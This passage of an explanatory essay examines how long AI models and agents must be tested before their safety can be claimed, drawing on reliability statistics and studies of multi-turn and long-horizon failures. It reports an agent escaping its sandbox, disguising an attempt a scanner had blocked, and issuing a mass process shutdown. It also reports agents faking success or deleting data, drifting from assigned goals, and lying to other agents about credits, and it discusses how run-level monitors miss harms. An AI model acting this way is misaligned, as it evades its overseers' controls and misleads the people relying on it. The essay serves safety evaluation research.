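The best-known calculation of this kind concerns self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, asked how far such cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013, motor vehicles in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock treat each mile as one trial. If R is the probability of getting through a mile without a death, and C is the confidence required, the number of clean miles is

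n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R)

For C = 95%, this is the rule of three, and the required distance is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it.

This is the minimum, because it assumes no deaths. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula for tests with failures, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years to drive. More common harms can be tested with far less driving. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would support a claim that the cars match the human injury rate.

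By the end of June 2026, Waymo, a robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation, but those miles included at least one death. *Data*, a news report on the company's record in Phoenix, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell into the road and died after being hit by an oncoming car. Waymo's car may not have been to blame, but the death still counts in a comparison with human drivers, because their death rate includes crashes regardless of blame. Waymo considers its mileage too small to compare deaths separately, but it reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That figure pools many versions of the software, because dividing the miles between versions would leave too few for each.

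Adding up miles assumes a constant hazard, so 100 cars that drive 2.75 million miles each count the same as 275,000 cars that drive 1,000 miles each. This may be a fair approximation for collisions in self-driving cars, since a car's 900th mile is much like its ninth. It fails for human drivers because they get tired. A million ten-minute trips would reveal almost nothing about who falls asleep after ten hours at the wheel. An agent whose context fills up over a long session may resemble the tired driver more than the self-driving car. If a company advertises ten million hours of safe operation, the first question is how long the individual sessions were.

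The calculation can still be useful when its assumption is wrong. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post by a researcher who has worked on the same problem, defends it as a check under the best possible conditions. If the miles would be too few even with no changes to the car or the roads, the safety claim is certainly too optimistic. Likewise, for late-onset harms, if a company's run-hours are too few to support a claim about long sessions under a constant hazard, they are also too few under a rising one.

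### Adding what the testers already know

Kalra and Paddock assume no knowledge of the car, but in practice nobody would put a car on the road without some reason to expect it to be safe. Bayesian statistics can take such reasons into account. The assessor starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and adjusts them as the test results come in. But she needs a probability for every possible rate, and when a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on details of the prior that she may have more or less made up.

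*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) avoids this with a method called *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor commits only to a limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the death rate is at or below our target." Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

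In their example, the target is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and the claim to be supported is only that the cars are as safe as humans. With clean miles, the least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability exactly on the target and the other 10% just above the human rate. The assessor therefore starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the cars, and she wants 95% confidence, which is odds of 19 to 1. If p is the human death rate per mile and ε is the target, n clean miles multiply her odds by about

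exp((p − ε)n)

She needs a factor of 19/9, or about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles instead of the 275 million in the RAND calculation. If she starts only 10% confident, her odds are 1 to 9. She then needs a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles, so with a weak prior this method requires more miles than RAND's.

Most of the saving comes from the initial 90%, so the argument is only as strong as the evidence for that figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the evidence could come from simple safety systems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify without understanding the machine learning. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is probably ordinary software around the model, such as a rule that prevents it from opening one client's files while it works for another. Confidence in the model's own behaviour is much harder to justify. A longer study, *Assessing Safety-Critical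 Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), proposes basing the starting figure on how many similar systems turned out to be free of safety faults after similar checks. Developers of language models have little experience of that kind. The study also recognises that thorough retraining may change the failure rate, so miles driven by the old version do not simply carry over to the new one.

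The Bayesian approach also shows why an assessor can learn less from many short tests than from a few long ones. Suppose she is 90% confident that an agent never leaks records, and gives a 10% chance that it starts leaking after two hours. A one-hour run will be clean in either case, so even after a million of them she should still be 90% confident. Now suppose that, if the agent has the fault, half of all runs leak within three hours. Each clean three-hour run then doubles her odds that the agent never leaks, and ten of them, or thirty hours of testing, bring her confidence above 99.9%.

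### When runs are not independent

Everything so far assumes that runs are independent. This is reasonable if each run starts from a clean state and testers draw its task at random from the tasks the system will be used for. Many evaluations are less varied. Suppose testers make 1,000 runs by repeating 40 scripted scenarios 25 times each, and each scenario nearly always turns out the same way. The test is then closer to 40 independent runs than to 1,000, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 7%.

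*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes several ways software failures can cluster. A car's software may make repeated mistakes during a stretch of difficult conditions, or a failure may corrupt the software's internal state and make the next failure more likely. An agent that keeps its memory between runs is vulnerable in the same way, because one bad note can spoil many later sessions. Successive hours within a single run are also correlated, which is another reason not to count a 48-hour run as 48 one-hour runs.

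Salako and Zhao model this with two numbers: x, the overall probability that a run fails, and λ, the probability that a run fails if the previous one did. The runs are independent if λ equals x, and failures cluster if λ is larger. They extend conservative Bayesian inference to an assessor who thinks the runs are probably independent. In one of their examples, she starts 75% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000, and wants to claim it is at most one in 10,000. As clean runs accumulate, her confidence in that claim first rises and then starts to fall.

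A very long clean record can be a reason to doubt the test. Suppose an assessor believes that the runs are independent and that the failure rate is one in 100,000. A million runs should then produce about ten failures, and the chance of seeing none is about 0.005%. Now suppose instead that the runs are perfectly correlated, so that either all of them fail or none does. If the overall failure rate is one in 10,000, the chance of a clean record is 99.99%, however many runs there are. A million clean runs therefore fit the second explanation far better, and the assessor should start to suspect that the test cases are too easy or that the graders are missing failures.

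Systems that might have no faults at all are an exception, because a faultless system would produce a perfect record. The assessor's confidence no longer falls, but it levels off below 100%. If she starts out 70% confident that the system is faultless and gives a 10% chance to clustered failures, her confidence cannot rise above about 87.5% in the least favourable case. This exception suits a simple shutdown system in a nuclear plant better than a language model, which nobody expects to be faultless.

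Salako and Zhao also find that a few isolated failures can eventually leave an assessor more confident than a perfect record would. A failure followed by a success shows that runs don't have to all turn out the same and that the graders can recognise a failure. But each extra failure also means that the assessor needs many more runs. AI testers can check their graders without waiting for a real failure by planting known harms in some transcripts, including late in long ones, and counting how many the graders catch.

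## Do chat models become less safe as a conversation grows longer?

Researchers have begun to record when chat models fail during a conversation, which testers need to know to work out how the hazard changes over time. In these experiments, models often become less safe when a user keeps pressing them. But much of the decline comes within the first few replies, and it is unclear how much the length of the conversation contributes on its own.

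In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that breaks OpenAI's own rules, which a test that stopped after the first response would miss.

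Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported "over 95% reliability" for its latest models on a new set of long conversations, which the company chose because they were likely to cause failures. This is a good result if it means that 95% of conversations contain no failure. But if it means that 95% of replies are acceptable, and failures are independent, only 36% of conversations with 20 replies would be free of failures.

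A model can also fail late without getting any worse, because the danger in a user's messages becomes clear only gradually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training for requests that look ordinary unless read alongside earlier signs of distress. In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI also introduced short, temporary notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. When the signs were spread over several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates or the lengths of the conversations, so these results don't show how often the model still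 fails or after how many messages. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

### When models abandon a correct answer

Academic researchers have published more detail about timing, though for less serious failures. For *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) asked nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 700 questions from 39 subjects. When a model answered correctly, a scripted user objected up to eight times, with messages such as "Are you sure?" or a claim to be an expert. They defined the onset time as the round in which the model first gave a wrong answer, and treated conversations that were still correct after eight rounds as censored. The data cover 36,951 turns.

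Li and colleagues analysed them with an *accelerated failure time model*, which treats a risk factor as something that speeds up the clock:

log T = μ + σε

Here T is the onset time, and μ depends on features of the conversation, such as the model, the subject and how abruptly the user's messages change. The random term ε stands for everything else, and σ sets how widely onset times vary. A feature that lowers μ by 0.69 halves the onset time, so a failure that would have come in round eight comes in round four. With one choice of distribution for ε, T follows the Weibull model with k = 1/σ.

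The main alternative, the *Cox model*, assumes that a risk factor multiplies the hazard by the same amount in every round. That assumption did not hold here for abrupt changes, whose effect varied over the conversation.

In tests on conversations held back for that purpose, the Weibull version correctly predicted which of two conversations would fail first about 87% of the time, compared with 86% for the basic Cox model and 50% for guessing. The difference was larger for the predicted probabilities. Li and colleagues scored these by the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, where zero is perfect and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The Weibull version scored 0.18 and the Cox model 0.34.

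The Weibull version's error falls to 0.027 in round eight, and a log-normal version's falls to zero. This is suspicious, because forecasts rarely become nearly perfect as they reach further ahead. The errors may be this low because the features summarise the whole conversation, including the total shift in the user's messages, and so partly reveal how long it lasted.

### Does accumulated drift protect a model?

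Li and colleagues converted each user message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured shifts as the distance between consecutive messages. Abrupt shifts were associated with much earlier failure. For GPT-4o, they were associated with an estimated hazard about 4.7 times as high and an expected onset time about 15% of what it would otherwise have been. However, the user's objections came from eight templates, so a large shift usually meant a switch from one kind of objection to another, such as from "Are you sure?" to proposing a particular wrong answer, rather than a change of topic. The new objection, rather than the size of the shift, may have caused the failure.

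By contrast, when the shifts so far added up to a higher total, onset took 1.4 to 2.6 times as long, depending on the model. Li and colleagues call this protective and suggest that models adapt as a conversation evolves.

Survivorship seems a more likely explanation. The total can grow only while the conversation lasts. A conversation that fails in round two has had time for one shift, while one that reaches round eight has had time for seven. Longer-lasting conversations would therefore tend to have higher totals even if the shifts did nothing to prevent failure.

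Li and colleagues argue that the effect is real because it also appears in the Cox model, which compares conversations that have reached the same round. This comparison avoids the birthday problem but not the effect of a mixed population. A conversation that has lasted through several large shifts is more likely to involve a question the chat model answers reliably. The analysis adjusts for subject and broad difficulty, but not for how reliably each chat model answers each question.

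They also report a result that points the other way. The quarter of conversations with the most accumulated shift had a median survival of 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 for low-risk conversations. Testers could settle the matter by copying one conversation, varying the earlier messages but not their number, and then raising the same objection in every copy.

### An early-warning monitor

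The same statistical model can also work as an alarm. In each round, Li and colleagues estimated the probability that a conversation which had not yet failed would do so within the next two rounds:

1 − S(t + 2)/S(t)

The monitor raised an alert when this probability passed a threshold. In a test on 140 held-out conversations, 88 of which ended in a wrong answer, it gave a warning in 76% of those 88, typically two rounds ahead, and raised a false alarm in 19% of the other conversations. A simpler alarm triggered only by shifts caught 62% of the wrong answers and had a false alarm rate of 32%.

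These conditions favoured the monitor because more than half of the conversations failed. If only one conversation in 1,000 led to harm and the monitor kept the same alert rates, it would raise about 250 false alarms for every harmful conversation it caught. The researchers also ran the monitor only on finished conversations, so they could not learn whether a warning would have helped prevent a failure.

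### Three shapes of hazard

The best evidence that models differ in when they fail comes from a version of the marshmallow test. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) had agents choose at each of 20 steps between taking one marshmallow, which ended the run, and waiting to receive two at the end. Across eight model families, 14,025 of 84,540 runs (16.6%) stopped early, and more than a third of those stopped at the first step. The hazard, which is the chance that a run still going would stop at a given step, followed three different patterns, and each calls for a different test.

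For GPT-4o-mini, the hazard was low and nearly flat. Where the hazard is flat, testers can replace a few long runs with many short ones. But a hazard that starts flat can still rise later, so testers can do this only for conversation lengths that some long runs have already covered.

Most of Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's risk of failure came in the first two or three steps. Many short runs would find most of these failures, and longer runs would mainly add steps where failures are rare. Averaging over a long run would also hide the early risk. For example, a 6% risk of failure at the first step and zero afterwards averages only 0.3% per step over 20 steps.

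The hazard for Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small-2505 peaked twice, at the start and again between steps 14 and 19. Suppose the hazard is 5% at the first step, 0.1% at each of the next 12, and 2% at each of the last seven. A test that ended after 13 steps would find failures in about 6% of runs. If testers assumed the hazard would stay low, they would predict failures in about 7% of runs by step 20, but the true figure would be over 18%. As with the patients who received contrast medium, a hazard that has fallen can rise again, so a long period of low hazard is not enough reason to stop a test. In this task, testers would have to go past step 14, and they could know this only if they had already run a test that long.

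These shapes depend on the set-up as well as the model. The odds of stopping at a given step were 8.65 times as high for agents told to play a child, and 5.6 times as high for agents told to play an older person, as for agents told to play an adult. When Bogdanov and colleagues removed the assigned roles, the early spike largely disappeared. They also classify Qwen3-235B inconsistently, describing it as near-flat in one place and as an example of the early spike in another.

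The late peak is particularly hard to interpret because the agents could see how many of the 20 minutes had passed. Some may have stopped because the end was near, rather than because they had waited for 14 steps. A tester who had seen only the 20-step version could not tell whether the peak would stay at step 14 or move to step 80 in a 100-step version.

### Drift that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that a model's behaviour drifts for a few turns and then settles. If so, a short test may be enough. At each turn, they compared the probabilities that a model assigned to possible next tokens with those of GPT-4.1, which stood in for a model that keeps to its goal. They measured the difference by *KL divergence*, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. In one task, models repeatedly rewrote a passage in a formal style while the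 user asked for something more conversational. In another, the models played customers of a shop or an airline.

Dongre and colleagues describe the divergence D from one turn to the next as

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

The function g is the systematic tendency to move up or down, η is random variation, and δ is the effect of any reminder of the original instructions. To estimate the tendency from data, they fitted a straight line:

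Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ

If b is negative, the divergence tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low, settling around −a/b. For Llama-3.1-8B in the rewriting task, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives a level of about 20.4. Reminders lowered it to 17.6. For Llama-3.1-70B, the estimated level rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7. In the customer task, reminders at turns four and seven reduced the average divergence of all three models by 6% to 12%, and an AI judge rated their replies higher.

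The equation can also be used to estimate how long a test needs to be. Each turn multiplies the remaining distance from the settled level by 1 + b. If b were −0.5, half the distance would remain after one turn and about 3% after five. In conversations without reminders, the fitted values of b ranged from −0.96 to −1.43, so less than 5% would remain after four turns. If the equation is right, testers could keep conversations to about five turns and run more of them rather than longer ones.

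The data are too weak to support such a short test. This method would also give a slope near −1 if the divergence D varied randomly around a fixed average, because an unusually high value is normally followed by a lower one. The slope therefore cannot distinguish a force that restores good behaviour from ordinary noise. Eight or ten turns could also easily miss a slow rise. One fit contradicts the theory, since Llama-3.1-8B with reminders had a slope of −2.44, which would make D swing further from its settled level every turn.

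Even if drift levels off, the cumulative risk of harm can keep growing. Suppose a model settles at a 1% chance of causing harm with each reply. Its behaviour is then stable, but the chance of at least one harmful reply reaches 63% after 100 turns. To justify a short test, testers would have to show that the chance of harm per reply settles close to zero.

Reminders may be more useful than the equation. That would fit with Ding and colleagues' finding that one short exchange could restore a coding agent's usual manner. But a company that relies on reminders has to test the model with them, at the intervals it will use in the product, and for long enough to learn whether later reminders work as well as the first.

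### Unsafe replies in newer tests

These three experiments measured stand-ins for harm, such as a wrong exam answer or a marshmallow taken too soon. A model that gives in on a physics question may still refuse to help someone hurt themselves. Many of the models are also old, and no run went beyond 20 steps. Several studies from 2026 come closer to measuring real safety failures.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) reports the longest conversations. Salmani and Lewis tested three open-weight models with two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a persistent user, and a separate AI classifier marked every reply as safe or unsafe. The study counts messages from both sides, so its "depth 101" is the model's 51st reply.

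| Model | Request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In every row, between two thirds and three quarters of the decline had happened by the sixth reply, so a six-reply test would have revealed the problem but understated its size. The figures give the share of replies that were safe at each point, not the share of conversations that had stayed safe until then, because conversations continued after the first unsafe reply. If only 15% of the 51st replies are safe, at least 85% of the conversations have contained an unsafe reply by then.

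Salmani and Lewis also found that the user's messages tended to become milder while the model's replies continued to get worse. This suggests that earlier concessions, which remain in the context, make later ones more likely. They interpret the result cautiously, since a message the classifier rates as harmless may still pursue the original request. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of length from that of pressure, because the longest conversations contain the most pressure. To isolate length, testers could make the same harmful request after one harmless exchange and after fifty.

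Other studies suggest that pressure from the user matters a great deal. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers, and compared different responses by the teenager within the same scenario. When the teenager pushed back, failure rates on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points for most chatbots, unless they were instructed to allow for teenage users.

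A chat model can become unsafe after a single follow-up. In *TAF-MED* (2026), simulated users said they intended to treat themselves, and each conversation lasted three turns. The first reply was safe in 2,915 of 4,000 conversations, but the second was unsafe in 1,565 of those, a hazard of 54%. The third reply was unsafe in 224 of the remaining 1,350, a hazard of 17%. Part of this fall probably reflects survivorship, since the conversations most prone to failure tended to fail earlier. About a fifth of the conversations with an unsafe second reply returned to a safe answer at the third, but the user had already received the dangerous advice.

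In conversations about mental health, failures may take longer to appear. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested nine widely used chatbots with simulated users and found that risk typically accumulated over several turns. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which covers a wider range of undesirable behaviour, selected 229 logged conversations that began without violations but had one later. Because it selected them for that pattern, they show that such conversations occur, but not how often.

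Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, measured how many turns it took for a model to cross a boundary, for example by promising a patient that they would definitely be fine. They wrote 50 fictional patients and had GPT-5.2 play them in conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek-chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-3. Each conversation ended at the first breach, which came on average at turn 9.21 when the patient followed a fixed plan and at turn 4.64 when the patient adapted to the model's replies. The overall share of conversations with a breach was similar in both cases, so a five-turn test could make the models look much safer if its patients followed a fixed plan than if they adapted.

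Even the figure of 9.21 depends partly on how the researchers paced the scripts. One fictional patient, a barista, spends the first six rounds talking about work, tips and her roommate. A breach is unlikely in those rounds, and 12 rounds of small talk would probably delay it further. A result such as "safe for nine turns" therefore means little unless testers also report what the user said in each turn.

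Training can delay failures too. In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on conversations of up to ten turns. The models became safer overall, but their remaining failures moved to later turns. A developer who always tests at the same length could therefore mistake a delay for an improvement, because some failures would now occur after the test ends.

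## What goes wrong only after an agent has run for hours, days or weeks?

Unlike a chat model, an agent can work for hours without a new message. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that when the company's staff tried out a model designed to work alone for very long periods, it misbehaved in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access to the model.

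In one incident, a model working on a public benchmark for training small language models had conflicting instructions. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on a public website, and the model followed those. It was running in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept it off the public internet, and it took about an hour to find a weakness in the sandbox. Earlier models had given up on posting the results. In another incident, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. When an automatic scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised its next one and told the user that it was trying to get past the scanner.

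A 30-minute test would have ended before the model got out of the sandbox. A week-long test of the earlier models would also have found nothing, because they stopped trying. The time limit is therefore only a maximum, and an agent that gives up after five minutes has been tested for only five minutes. But one onset time from one run is little evidence for deciding how long a test should be. OpenAI does not report how many sessions its staff ran, how often they went wrong, or when in a session the other failures began.

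The company then turned the incidents into new tests. It says that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training the model to remember them made it follow them for longer. It also built a monitor that examines the whole run rather than one action at a time, and can pause the session and alert the user.

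To check these safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and the company rated all the misses low severity. One miss was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop. It did no damage only because it timed out, so it looks more serious when judged by the damage it could have done. After several weeks of restored but limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards, and it argues that the episode supports releasing models in stages. However, the new tests have the same weakness as their source, because they cover only failures that staff noticed, in sessions only as long as the ones staff happened to run.

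### Why agents fail late

The simplest reason for a harm to appear late is that the agent keeps trying. If each attempt to get round a restriction has a 1% chance of success, an agent that gives up after ten attempts gets through about 10% of the time, while one that makes 300 attempts gets through about 95% of the time. Because the chance is the same on every attempt, testers could replace one run of 300 attempts with 30 runs of ten. Short runs are no longer an adequate substitute if the agent learns from its failures, because each new run begins without that knowledge, or if it looks for a way round only after it has used up the permitted options.

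An agent can also stop following an instruction that it received hours earlier. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) distinguishes two causes. The context may overflow, so that the software drops or shortens old text, or the instruction may still be there but no longer affect what the agent does. In one example, a user tells a database agent "never touch the payments schema", and in a much later clean-up step the agent proposes deleting an index from the payment tables. Testers can calculate roughly when a context will overflow and make sure that some runs go past that point, but they have no similar way to predict when an agent will start to overlook an instruction that is still in its context.

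Mistakes can also build on one another. Suppose an agent fails to exclude deleted records from an early table and bases every later report on it. The mistake happens in the first hour, but the harm comes when somebody acts on the last report. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and classified 6,967 mistakes, or nearly three per run. After the first mistake, the agents often failed to recover and rarely noticed the error, so the run continued and still looked correct. Recovery depended on the task and on how much feedback the environment gave. In some runs that counted as solved, the agent had deleted data or faked its success. Qi and colleagues point out that the usual success measures do not penalise an agent for taking unnecessary risks to reach a correct result.

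Wang and colleagues found that success rates stayed fairly steady or declined slowly as tasks first grew longer, then dropped sharply. They lengthened tasks by adding subtasks, and collected more than 3,100 runs across websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. If the hazard of an unrecoverable mistake were constant, success rates would fall fastest at first, so the results suggest that the hazard rises with the length of the task. But adding subtasks also makes a task harder to plan, and the two effects are difficult to separate. The drop came after very few subtasks on websites and considerably later in operating systems and databases. The plotted results come from GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both released in 2025, and newer models probably reach the drop later.

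Over a long run, an agent's memory and working environment can also fill up. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' agents became less safe as their memories filled. The model that issued the shutdown command that OpenAI's safeguards missed was trying to stop everything at once, after its unfinished searches had piled up until every command hung. A short session would probably have produced too few stuck searches to cause trouble.

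Harm can also come from a sequence of steps that each look acceptable, as in the scanner case. Such harm is delayed only by the time the agent needs to complete the sequence. But as with chat transcripts, testers who grade one action at a time may miss the harm however long the test runs.

### Keeping to a goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep to a goal as their context fills. Each agent managed investments for a fictional firm, and each step of the simulation represented three months of trading. The researchers instructed the agent to pursue one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, then pushed it towards a conflicting goal, such as maximising profit. They did this with news about successful rivals and emails from unhappy investors, but never directly ordered the agent to change course.

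They measured drift as

drift = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ is the share of available money that the agent invested in stocks that fitted its goal. φ_b is that share in a baseline run without pressure, and φ_e is the share in the run under test. An agent that invested 80% of its money in such stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure would score 0.2. The researchers counted negative scores as zero and then averaged the scores over 20 pairs of runs. Chance differences between runs therefore can't cancel out, and very small average scores mean little.

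In the hardest version, the agent first had to pursue the conflicting goal for a while as a means to an end, and then return to the original one. Every model drifted more the longer it had pursued the conflicting goal. GPT-4o mini drifted at every length, and substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its original goal even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. In 240 runs, it never invested a smaller share of its money in the right stocks than in the baseline run. Its only lapse was that, under the most difficult conditions, it sometimes failed to sell stocks left over from pursuing the conflicting goal.

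The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal. In the runs with a detour, Arike and colleagues told the agent that its assigned goal was its only goal and that it should ignore the alternative. In a simpler test without a detour, they also tried plainer instructions to maximise profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then had a drift score above 0.9 after 30 steps, far worse than GPT-4o mini. A claim that the model keeps to its goal for 100,000 tokens therefore holds only for the specific instructions and task tested.

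The researchers also tested whether length alone causes drift by replacing the detour with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Nearly all the drift scores were much lower. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings and kept the user's messages, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. Arike and colleagues conclude that agents drift mainly because they imitate the behaviour already in their context, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Given the repeated-token result, testers who pad an agent's context with filler to imitate a long run may find little drift, however much filler they add.

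Newer models do much better on the original task. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure, except in GPT-4o mini, kept for comparison. They then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini-2.5-Flash continued in the wrong direction. Models that reason before they answer did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a harder takeover after a 32-step detour, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps.

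Most of the models that failed the harder takeover had recognised the right goal. They invested new money correctly but did not sell the old holdings. Arike and colleagues had found that when older models stated their goal at the end of a run, the statement agreed well with their drift score. Testers probably shouldn't rely on such statements from newer models, which may name the right goal and still not fully act on it.

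These takeovers show that counting exposure from a model's own first step can be misleading. A company may upgrade an agent mid-project, or have one agent hand its work to another, and the new model then starts with a context that may already contain bad behaviour. Several of the newer models had passed the 30-step test from a clean start but failed within ten steps of taking over.

The effect depends on the task. Most of the models recovered after a takeover in a second simulation, where agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency-room queue, under pressure to go by medical need instead. Menon and colleagues used only five or ten runs per condition, and every takeover under pressure continued the same GPT-4o mini run, so another run might have been easier or harder to recover from.

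*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives exact figures for how many interactions groups of agents have before they drift. The figures come from a simulation built on assumptions about agents' behaviour, not from observations of agents, so they are no basis for choosing a test length.

### Fifteen days in a simulated town

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran agents for much longer. They set up five simulated towns, each with ten agents in roles such as scientist or mediator. The agents could visit more than 40 places and use more than 120 tools. They kept memories and diaries, traded credits, and could pass laws with 70% of the vote. An agent died if it ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove it. Every town had the same rules against theft, violence, arson and deception. Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth mixed all four.

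| Town | Alive after 15 days | Punches, thefts and arson | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | None | 332 votes on 58 proposals |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Rose steadily throughout | Moderate voting |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | Rose quickly until the town died out | A few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | Very few | No votes |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | The most voting, with little agreement |

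Much of the trouble started early. The Grok agents were all dead within four days, and the Gemini agents committed crimes at a nearly constant rate, so a test of a day or two might well have revealed the problem. The GPT-5-mini town is a better example of late failure. Its agents committed so few crimes that a tester who counted only crimes in the first days would have considered the town safe. But the agents never organised themselves, and they all died well before day 15. Since nobody voted, they must have run out of energy. The onset time therefore depends partly on how fast the platform drains an agent's energy, which the designers choose.

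Akkil and colleagues report that the towns had clearly diverged within the first week and that their outcomes were more or less fixed by then. They suggest that a short early period may be enough to predict the rest, which would roughly halve the length of such a test. But early signs are easier to recognise when the outcome is already known. In the mixed town, crime rose quickly and then levelled off, so extending the early trend would have greatly overestimated it. A fair check would be to run new towns and record a prediction for each on day seven, before the outcome is known, much as drug companies recorded their predictions before they had the results of two-year rat studies.

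A town could also look safe by one measure and unsafe by another. The Claude agents committed no crimes, but they had the most verified deception. In 18 cases, an agent asked others for credits and claimed to have none, while the town's accounts showed that it had some. The researchers found such cases by having an AI classifier search the logs and then checking its results against the records. In the mixed town, they could confirm deception in only 12 of the 28 statements the classifier flagged. Some of the others were true reports of thefts and fires. Few testers could read 15 days of logs themselves, so most would need an automatic search and reliable records to check its results against.

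The mixed town also suggests that agents behave differently depending on which other agents are around them. The Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they were only with each other, but in 0.4% in the mixed town. The Claude agents committed no crimes on their own and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the influence works in both directions, but three crimes are too few to support that.

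The experiment has other limits. The researchers ran each town several times but report only one run of each, and they don't say how many runs there were. They say that the general pattern was the same in every run but the figures varied, and they do not claim to rank the models. The ten agents in a town react to one another, so each town counts as one independent run rather than ten. All four models were cheaper versions rather than their makers' best. The paper describes the 15 days as real time in one place and simulated time in another, so it is unclear how long the agents ran. The researchers work for Emergence AI, which built the platform, and they argue in the paper that the field needs more tests of this kind.

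### A simulated year in business

*Vending-Bench* (2025), from the testing company Andon Labs, gives an agent a simulated vending machine to run. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each task is easy, so failures should mostly reflect the length of the run. According to The Decoder, a run took about 2,000 interactions, 25 million tokens and five to ten hours of real time. The agents' performance often deteriorated. According to a forum summary of the paper, agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders and got stuck in strange loops of behaviour, and every model had some runs that broke down.

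A later version covers a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. A model's score is its average year-end balance over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon Labs estimates that a skilled person could make about $63,000.

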